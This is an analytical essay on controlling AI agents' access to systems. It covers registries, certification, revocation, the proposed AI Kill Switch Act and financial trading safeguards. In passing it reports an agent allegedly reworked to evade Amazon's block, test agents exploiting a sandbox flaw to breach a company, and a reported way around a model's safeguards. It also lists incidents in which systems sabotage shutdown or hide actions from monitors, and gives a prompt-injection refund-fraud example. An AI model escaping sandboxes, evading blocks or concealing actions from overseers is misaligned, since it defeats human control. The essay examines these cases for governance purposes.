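Aylward's *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (2026) proposes a much stricter system. Regional authorities would register agents, test them in a sandbox and assign each to one of five risk tiers. A locked component inside every agent would intercept risky operations. Agents for critical infrastructure, in the second-highest tier, would need attestation from two different kinds of protected hardware and continuous contact with the authority. The authority would have a tenth of a second to answer a request for approval. After five minutes offline, such an agent could carry out only safe operations that the authority had approved in advance. Cloud companies and internet providers would refuse service to agents on a quarantine list.

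AIGA is an individual internet draft, not an adopted standard. People can submit such drafts without endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts are valid for at most six months, and Aylward's was due to expire on July 30, 2026. A company that built its gate around AIGA would have no assurance that anyone else's agents could use it.

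| Proposal | Who can refuse an agent | Who can see its activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Assurance Boundary | The system's owner | The system's owner |
| Registry with agent profiles | Any business that chooses to check | The businesses it deals with; the registry holds identities |
| AIGA | A regional authority, with cloud and internet providers | The authority, through uploaded logs |

Owners lose more privacy as they hand over more information. Hadfield and colleagues compare agent identifiers to passports, which can reveal where someone went and what they did, and they recommend collecting as little data as possible. An authority could learn from AIGA's logs which suppliers a water company uses and how it runs its plant, and anyone planning an attack would want to steal the logs. Even people without agents would have to keep proving that they aren't agents.

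Competition could suffer too. Registration would add to the compliance costs that burden small developers most. AIGA would also have Amazon, Microsoft and Google deny cloud services to quarantined agents, even though all three sell agents themselves. A platform that sells its own agents has a similar conflict of interest when it decides which rival agents to admit.

### Amazon and Perplexity

That conflict is central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI start-up. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon.

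A browser can announce an agent in its user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website what software is visiting. Perplexity chose not to do this with its browser, Comet. In an October 2025 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer for Amazon accused the company of persistently refusing to operate transparently. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it blocked Comet's agent on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get around the block.

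Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it and then vacated it on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes a person who enters a computer without permission, that the assistant is a tool rather than a person, and that, on the evidence so far, the customer is the one who uses it to enter Amazon's computers. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges. It left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

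Civil liberties groups had opposed Amazon's interpretation. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling legally and technically right. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a joint brief that Amazon's interpretation would chill journalism and research, which also use automated tools to collect information from websites.

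The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways or on different facts. Amazon has since relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As of late September, Amazon had no injunction against Perplexity, and the contract dispute had yet to be decided.

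Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. According to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026), Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

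Some of Amazon's complaints would justify a gate at any company. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can't see passwords. Other complaints are commercial, such as that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages. Amazon has sold its own agents since 2025, and the Ninth Circuit found that it had only weak evidence of security risks from Perplexity's assistant. Zhang and Xu's right of entry for certified agents is meant for this kind of case. *Amazon’s fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) leaves open whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents at all.

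### Agents that get around the gate

The dispute also shows that access control is weak when an agent works through a person's account, because the agent looks like that person. A shop with millions of customers can't easily demand more than a password. The water company has fewer users, so it can be stricter. It could give agents separate accounts, forbid staff to share theirs, and require a physical security key for any large payment. The approval problem would remain, because an employee could still leave the key plugged in and press it whenever the agent asks.

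A gate can easily keep out unregistered agents by rejecting everyone without a credential. A registry doesn't help against agents that steal a credential or exploit a flaw in the gate, the way OpenAI's test agents exploited a flaw in their sandbox. Hadfield and colleagues point out that investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, but that a victim might have nobody to pursue if the attacker hides its tracks or the agent is running with no human in charge.

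Open-weight models weaken controls that depend on the developer, but a gate at the protected system can block a privately run copy just as it can block any other agent. In one of He and Yu's case studies, an organisation lets an outside model plan repairs but never gives it credentials. Local software checks each step of the plan and carries it out.

A government might also want to ban the use of open-weight models from certain countries in sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would be hard to enforce at the gate, because a request to start a pump looks the same whichever model produced it. A water company would need its suppliers to disclose the model inside each product, as in Hadfield and colleagues' agent profile, and would need a way to verify what they disclose. Permissions would still need limits under such a ban, because an American model with too much access can also delete a database.

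Foreign operators are a problem mainly after something has gone wrong. The gate can refuse their agents as easily as local ones, but a foreign registry may not reveal who is responsible, and a foreign court may not enforce a fine. Aylward lists agents operating from permissive jurisdictions as a threat, and proposes authorities in several regions that share a quarantine list. This depends on internet providers around the world honouring the list, and an operator could try to return under a new identity.

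### What liability adds

If an agent gets past the gate, the employee who lent it an account or the firm whose unregistered agent broke in may still have to pay for the damage. Hadfield and colleagues think existing negligence, property and company law can hold people accountable for agents without making the agents legal persons. But Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

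The threat of liability affects an operator's decisions only to the extent that it expects to pay. A rough formula for the yearly cost it expects is:

expected liability = *p* × *t* × min(*D*, *A*)

Here *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *t* the chance that the victim traces it to the operator and wins the case, *D* the damage, and *A* the most the operator can pay. Suppose a gate would cost $60,000 a year and prevent an accident that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so the gate is worth building. But if victims succeed only half the time and the operator has only $4 million, the operator expects to pay $20,000 a year without the gate, so it saves money by not building one.

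In this invented example, a registry that made every accident traceable and every claim successful would raise the expected cost to $40,000. Compulsory insurance for the full damage would raise it to $50,000 if the premium matched the risk. Neither is enough alone, but together they would raise it to $100,000, making it cheaper to build the gate. Identity rules and insurance therefore encourage building gates even where no law requires them.

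Some proposals could weaken this incentive. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create companies that people own but only agents run, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July, according to Hadfield and colleagues. They warn that people could use legal personhood for agents to evade liability. An operator could reduce *A* in the formula by putting its agent in a company that owns almost nothing.

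Aylward would limit the liability of certified operators and make uncertified ones fully and personally liable. This gives operators a strong reason to get certified, but certified operators would then have less to lose from an accident. If Zhang and Xu are right that developers invest just enough to pass, limiting liability after certification would remove one of the few remaining reasons to invest more.

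## Withdrawing a certificate and shutting an agent down

A certificate describes an agent at the time the examiner tested it. Access should end when the agent no longer matches that description, or when new evidence casts doubt on the test result. A certificate can expire on a set date unless the certifier renews it. The certifier or the system's owner can also suspend access while someone investigates. The certifier can revoke the certificate too, in which case the developer has to apply again.

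### What should trigger a retest or a stop

The table applies this to the water company's purchasing agent. In a short review, the examiner looks at what changed and reruns only the tests the change could affect.

| Event | Suitable response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Full retest before the new version gets access | Certifier |
| New tool that can pay, delete or send | Full retest, with the tool switched off until then | Certifier |
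| New tool that only reads | Short review, or a full retest if it reads text from outsiders | Certifier |
| Changed setting within the certificate's limits, such as a lower payment cap | A log entry | Company |
| Changed setting beyond those limits, such as a second purchasing network | Short review, or a full retest if the agent meets new kinds of data | Certifier |
| Serious incident | Immediate stop, then an investigation | Company stops the agent; certifier decides whether it returns |
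| Newly found weakness | Immediate stop if someone could exploit it now, otherwise tighter limits and a deadline for fixing it | Company at first, then certifier |
| Expiry date | Access ends automatically | Nobody needs to |

A new model needs the full test because nobody can tell from a version number which behaviours have changed. The company can keep using the old version during the test, but only while the developer still offers it. The company's contract should therefore require the developer to give notice of a model's retirement, with a notice period longer than a retest takes.

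An agent should be easier to suspend than to restart. The company, the certifier and the developer should each be able to suspend it without the others' consent, but only the certifier should be able to restore the certificate, because the company saves money by using the agent and the developer makes money by selling it. Outsiders should be able to report a problem but not to suspend the agent, because otherwise a rival could shut it down with a false report.

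A withdrawal also has to reach the company's gateway quickly. If the gateway updates its list of valid certificates once a day, a revoked agent could still make 40 payments of up to $5,000 each, or $200,000 in total. Checking before every payment, as He and Yu's broker does before risky changes, removes most of that exposure.

Newly found weaknesses are the hardest case, because the evidence is often thin. Suppose *q* is the chance that the weakness is real and someone will exploit it, *h* the daily loss if so, and *c* the daily cost of stopping. The company should stop the agent when:

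*qh* > *c*

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain phrase in an email makes the agent pay unlisted accounts. If *q* is 10% and *h* is $20,000 (all figures here are invented), the expected loss from leaving the agent running is $2,000 a day. A company whose staff have forgotten how to pay invoices might lose $5,000 a day by stopping the agent, so it would keep it running. If two clerks could take over for $600 a day, the company would stop it. A good fallback therefore makes it sensible to act on weaker evidence.

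### The government's suspension of two models

The US government forced a suspension over a reported weakness in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

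Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new frontier model releases. The government relaxed the controls on June 30, after more than two weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026).

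Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the weakness minor, and the government hasn't published the evidence that would settle the matter. But the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Representative Ted Lieu draws a similar lesson in *AI is already too powerful* (2026), where he calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument" and complains that it offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

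### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu's alternative is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill he introduced in the U.S. Congress with the Republican Nathaniel Moran on July 23. It would initially cover AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

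Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Tests don't count. Outside testing, any of the following would qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
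- Its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- Its developer or operator loses control, meaning that the system pursues a goal they didn't intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and changing safety restrictions without permission.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would report to Congress.

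The company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Most violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. After 25 days at the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold would owe a full year's covered revenue.

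The definition of an incident covers events of very different severity, from a disaster that kills ten people to an agent hiding one trivial action from a monitor, even if nobody is harmed. In the second case, only the proportionality requirement would restrain the Secretary.

The definition also fits the events behind the bill badly. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the June suspension. The breach began in a test, and the bill exempts some tests. Its exemption for red-teaming (adversarial testing) requires a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so a court could decide either way on whether the breach was covered. In June there was a reported weakness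 but, as far as the public knows, no covered incident, so the emergency power probably wouldn't have applied. The Commerce Department could still have used export controls, which the bill doesn't change.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no condition that an agent must meet before it gets access to anything. The water company or the agent's developer could connect an untested agent to the company's pumps without violating the bill. The company itself wouldn't have to keep an off-switch either, because it uses the agent but doesn't offer it to others.

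The required controls also work only on models that the developer still hosts, not on downloaded copies of open-weight models. CISA would have to consider how companies release their models when it updated the definitions, but a new definition wouldn't give developers control over those copies.

Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to limiting access. It would have NIST write standards and guidelines for identifying agents, monitoring them and letting people grant and revoke their access, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. An owner or a regulator would still have to require these standards to make them a hard limit.

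### Objections to a government off-switch

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1993 encryption chip designed by the National Security Agency. The chip gave the government guaranteed access to private communications, and within a year researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The piece argues that a mandatory off-switch would build a point of failure into the banks, power grids and water systems that use agents.

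The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bill would have companies operate the switch, not the government. Companies that host models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did on the day it received the directive. Most of the vulnerability therefore already exists, though a legal duty to obey orders at once would give attackers a new reason to forge one. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of new risks to infrastructure, and argues for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. These measures are compatible with an off-switch, and a company that relies on agents needs them whether or not the bill passes.

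The concern about government power is harder to dismiss. CyberScoop's piece argues that CISA would have too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, and that foreign governments would avoid American agents that Washington could turn off. The June directive gives them a reason to, because it singled out foreigners. The bill improves on that directive by defining incidents, allowing smaller responses and providing for appeals. But it requires the Secretary to explain the decision to Congress but not to the company, so a company could again receive an order without the evidence behind it.

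One clause of the bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the product's terms of service. It isn't clear whether companies would have to suspend every account the Secretary identifies. If they would, the government could cut off a customer over something far less serious than a covered incident, and the bill gives that customer no appeal.

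Giella reports that Bill Gates considers the debate premature because AI systems don't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. But an off-switch is most useful while systems still can't resist it, and monitoring alone can record the damage an agent does but can't stop it.

### Prospects in the new Congress

As of November 30, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress convenes on January 3.

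The AI Kill Switch Act's chances in the House should improve once Democrats have the majority and Lieu holds their fourth-highest post. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu expects more hearings and votes on AI. Lieu also plans to publish a separate bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. That bill could supply some of the advance checks that the Act lacks.

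The bill may struggle to become law. President Trump said before the midterms that a Democratic victory would turn him into "Mr. Veto", and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September the Senate blocked a similar proposal from a Republican, John Kennedy. But Lieu's bill has a Republican co-sponsor, and his office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

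### When an essential service depends on the agent

Stopping an agent can cause the kind of harm that the stop was supposed to prevent. If the reservoir agent loses access overnight and the pumps stop with it, the town may have no water by morning.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this only in part. When Homeland Security writes the rules on shutdown capability, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat these instructions. It calls only for proportionate action and sets no minimum notice for customers. The Secretary might not know which services would fail, because developers often can't see what their customers have connected to a model. A registry of critical uses would help, and so would suspending a misbehaving account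 before stopping the whole model.

In June, customers could easily fall back on older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Fortune reported were still available. The consultancy Gartner warns companies not to count on a fallback like this. In *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, it advises them to design agents that can switch to another developer's model or to an open-source model on the company's own servers.

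This advice conflicts with certification. The purchasing agent's certificate names one model, so replacing that model in an emergency puts an untested agent in charge of payments while staff are busy. The company would have to certify the agent with its backup model in advance and keep that certificate up to date, which could nearly double the cost of testing. An earlier version of the same model also needs a valid certificate, and it may share the weakness that led to the shutdown.

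For pumps, the old fixed schedule is probably a better fallback, as long as the controller returns to it automatically when valid commands stop arriving. The schedule wastes some electricity, but it doesn't depend on any AI company.

Manual operation is also possible, but it may fail when many agents stop at once. Suppose each of the company's 40 stations has a tank with 2,100 cubic metres to spare and its district uses 300 an hour, so each station has seven hours before its tank runs dry. If an engineer needs two hours to reach a station and set its pumps by hand, a single failure can be handled in time. But if the developer turns off the model behind all 40 agents and the company has eight engineers on duty, they can reach only 24 stations before the tanks at the other 16 run dry. A staffing plan that assumes stations fail one at a time will therefore provide far too few engineers for a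 shutdown order.

Drills can expose this before an emergency does. The company could turn off one agent without warning on an ordinary night, with an engineer standing by, and later turn off all 40. It should measure how long the staff take and check that the pumps, alarms and passwords work without the agent. Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. Even after 12 monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

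The drill should include switching the agent back on. An agent that resumes last night's plan could reverse changes the engineers made by hand. It should therefore have to read the current water levels and pump settings, and get an engineer's approval for a new plan, before the controller accepts its commands again.

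## Applying the gates to financial agents

Stock markets have had hard gates for automated trading for more than a decade. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers, the firms that connect investors to an exchange, to check every order before it reaches the exchange. The rule applies equally whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chose the trade.

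### Checks before each order

Under the rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop an order if:

- it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size is outside set bounds, or it looks like a duplicate
- it fails a legal requirement that applies before an order goes in
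- the customer may not trade that security
- it comes from a person or account that the broker hasn't approved.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own credit limit. The only exception is that a broker may hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

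The rule contains no dollar figures. Each broker sets its own limits, which must be "appropriate", so the gate's strictness depends on the broker.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when a software error cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

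Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange to launch a programme for retail orders. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Engineers wrote new code for the router and reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and it never retested the function. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

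When the market opened, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million per minute of trading. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

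The SEC found several gaps, and most of them would have been cheap to close:

- **No check at the exit.** Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but it didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- **No automatic stop.** The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected this limit to the router. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.
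- **A monitor that relied on people.** Staff watched a screen that showed positions but not limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- **Ignored warnings.** Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- **No plan for disconnecting.** Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading.

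Knight also had a certificate, which its chief executive had signed in March 2012, but by mistake it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The first review behind it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Feeding the router a flood of duplicate orders in a test would probably have exposed the problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

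### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The EU goes into more detail about what a firm must do before and after it starts trading. Its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, sets general duties for firms that use trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) turns them into specific requirements:

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
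| Before use | Test the algorithm away from live trading, have a designated person authorise it, and set limits on its orders, positions and markets |
| Before each order | Block orders with abnormal prices, values or sizes, and cap the number of messages |
| During trading | Monitor in real time with alerts within five seconds, and disable the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on |
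| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| After a substantial change | Test again |
| Every year | Assess its own compliance, and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months |

The limit on repeated executions is meant to stop the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses. The annual assessment is weaker because the firm assesses itself. Its risk managers write the report, its internal auditors check it and its senior management approves it, so a gap that none of them thinks of could remain, as it did at Knight.

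After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed these controls in 2024 and found that most firms had them but that they were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore explains that a trader must not be able to override a "hard block" or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The briefing isn't binding, though the requirement to block such orders is.

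### What carries over to language-model agents

The checks on each order apply to AI agents almost unchanged, because they examine the order and not the reasoning behind it. A language-model agent that misreads a news story and tries to buy a hundred times too many shares would be subject to the same size limit as a trader who mistyped an order. Having a person approve the agent's orders doesn't remove the EU's requirements for algorithmic trading. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software decides the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a trader must approve each one.

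Testing requirements are harder to apply to AI agents. A conventional trading algorithm takes in numbers such as prices and volumes, so a firm can test it on years of past data. A language-model agent may also read news, emails and company filings, any of which could contain a prompt injection, meaning text that the agent mistakes for instructions. EU firms must have testing methods which ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", but nobody knows how to ensure that for an agent that reads text from untrusted sources.

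Updates are a related problem. ESMA suggests retesting when a firm retrains a machine-learning component or replaces an outside supplier, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A bank that rents its model from a developer may not hear about small adjustments, but it remains fully responsible. ESMA also expects the bank to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent, which a gate on the bank's own side makes possible.

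Financial agents also do things that have no price or quantity. A gate can reject an order at ten times the market price, but there's no similar test for an email that persuades a customer to move a pension. The EU's emergency stop cancels unexecuted orders, so it can't recall sent emails or reverse completed trades, as most of Knight's were.

### What financial authorities have said about agents

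These trading rules are binding. What authorities have said about agents in particular is mostly advice.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, discussed the risks of agents for the first time in its annual report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report was mildly worded and listed steps that firms "may want to consider" (DLA Piper, 2025). In January 2026, FINRA asked firms how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

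FINRA's next report, published on December 7, 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists narrow system access, detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down among the suggested practices. FINRA also suggests giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. A broker that followed this literally could let an agent research a trade but not place it. This suggestion is stricter than the Market Access Rule, but it is not binding.

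US bank regulators, by contrast, excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on managing model risk (SR 26-2, issued in April 2026) as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. Banks have to rely on their general risk management for these systems instead.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms on November 24 that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's duties when it uses agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. The Bank of England has been more concerned with markets as a whole, and its Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on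 AI risk that extend to agents.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is among the bodies that have called AI a threat to financial stability. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) lists their concerns as stretched valuations, rising borrowing by retail investors and cyber weaknesses. None of these is specific to agents or establishes what a bank should let an agent access.

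### What a payment agent may do and who bears the loss

Trading rules don't apply to the water company's purchasing agent, because paying an invoice isn't a securities trade. Its permissions depend on its mandate, the authority a customer gives someone to pay on the customer's behalf.

A mandate to pay one supplier $4,200 on the first of the month leaves an agent little room for error. A mandate to "keep us supplied with chlorine for under $20,000 a month" leaves much more, because it isn't clear whether the agent may pay a new supplier in advance or buy a cheap product that doesn't suit the plant.

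A gate at the bank can enforce the payee, the maximum payment, the total and the expiry date, but, like the pump controller, it cannot check the payment's purpose. One of the risks FINRA names is an agent acting beyond its user's intention, according to Deschamps Marquis in *FINRA's 2026 Report Addresses Emerging Trends and Current Practices*. The company could reduce this risk by using two mandates. A broad one would let the agent compare suppliers and negotiate, and a second would authorise one exact payment. The company could issue the second kind in advance for regular suppliers.

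If the agent pays the wrong account anyway, the chance of getting the money back depends on the type of payment. In the United States, the position is roughly this:

| Payment | Can the payer get it back? |
|---|---|
| Credit card | Often, by disputing the charge |
| Bank transfer through the ACH network | Sometimes, since the sender can reverse errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount within five banking days |
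| Wire transfer | Rarely, because once the receiving bank has accepted it, a cancellation needs that bank's agreement |
| Instant payment | Only if the recipient returns it |

The purchasing agent should therefore use the slower payment methods where it can. An instant payment saves a day or two, which matters little for a chlorine invoice.

US law often limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports a theft promptly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means to do so and hasn't told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The law was written with people in mind, and how it applies to software is unsettled. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated a shopping assistant as the customer's tool. That case concerned a different law, but if courts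 took the same view of payments, they would treat an agent's mistake as the customer's own.

Businesses have less protection. If a bank follows a commercially reasonable security procedure that the water company agreed to, the company usually bears the loss from a fraudulent wire. An agent with valid credentials would pass that procedure. The company could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but only if their contract allows it.

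### Why a cap on each payment isn't enough

Suppose the water company also has an agent that handles billing complaints and may refund up to $500 at a time. Someone discovers a phrase that makes it grant any refund. Twenty refunds of $480 go through because each is under the cap, and the company loses $9,600.

A limit of $2,000 a day would stop the fifth refund, since four come to $1,920 and a fifth would bring the total to $2,400. But if the limit resets at midnight, the fraudster can take $1,920 just before and another $1,920 just after. A limit over any 24 hours prevents that. A patient fraudster could still collect the full $9,600 in five days, so the company also needs a limit over a longer period. A limit of $3,000 over any seven days would let through six refunds, totaling $2,880.

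The total also has to cover the right group. If the fraudster uses 20 customer accounts, each account gets only one refund and looks normal. Adding up refunds by destination would show that all 20 went to the same bank account. If they went to 20 different banks, only the agent's own total, counted across every copy of the agent, would reveal the problem.

A gate can apply all these limits with a single rule. It allows a payment of *x* only if, for every group *g* that the payment belongs to:

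*S*(*g*) + *x* ≤ *L*(*g*)

Here *S*(*g*) is the amount already paid or reserved for that group within its time window, and *L*(*g*) is the group's limit. Counting reserved money prevents simultaneous requests from together exceeding the limit. Suppose three refunds totaling $1,440 have gone out today, and two more requests arrive at the same instant. If the gate checks both against $1,440, both pass, and the total reaches $2,400. The gate therefore has to reserve the money for the first request before it checks the second. The European Commission likewise requires trading firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits left out orders that had not yet been filled.

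ESMA applies similar logic to large orders that software splits into pieces. It expects firms to check each piece, and also to check the original order and the running total, partly to catch loops.

Limits on totals will sometimes block legitimate work. If a faulty meter overcharges 300 households, the agent will reach its limit within minutes, while most of them are still waiting for refunds. The EU's rules for blocked trades offer a sensible model for exceptions. They let a firm allow a particular trade temporarily, in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. The water company could approve refunds for the 300 households as one batch and keep the ordinary limit for everything else.

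### Tracing a decision to someone accountable

Totals don't help a lender when its agents turn down a loan for a reason nobody can reconstruct. US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. This is easy enough when one employee or one scoring formula makes the decision.

Giving an applicant accurate reasons for a refusal is much harder when several agents are involved. Suppose one agent retrieves the applicant's documents, a second summarises them and a third makes the decision. The second misreads a monthly income as a yearly one, and the lender sends a letter citing insufficient income. The letter reports what the third agent considered, but the applicant's income was sufficient. Guda and colleagues point out that if a prompt injection caused the error, the lender has a legal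 problem as well as a security one, because it has already sent an inaccurate notice.

Their paper draws on a system of agents that checked the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. The system finished about four in five cases the same day, when the work used to take several days. Internal audit, not adversarial testing, uncovered the most consequential failures. In one, the agents' document store still contained an outdated policy, so they demanded extra proof from customers who no longer needed to provide it. In another, the system had logged the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match them to the decisions they had affected.

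Guda and colleagues also found agents using accounts with far more permissions than their tasks needed. The lender's identity system treated every user as an employee with a job description and had no process for giving an agent narrow, temporary rights. Auditors can count the excess permissions as a failure of control even if nobody misuses the account.

As a remedy, they propose attaching one case number to everything the agents do for an applicant and recording each message that passes between agents. They prove that their check can then determine from the case number alone whether the record satisfies five control requirements, such as minimal access to tools. This would have caught the unmatched logs. But a complete record shows which documents reached a model, not how much each one influenced it, so the lender may still be guessing when it states the main reason.

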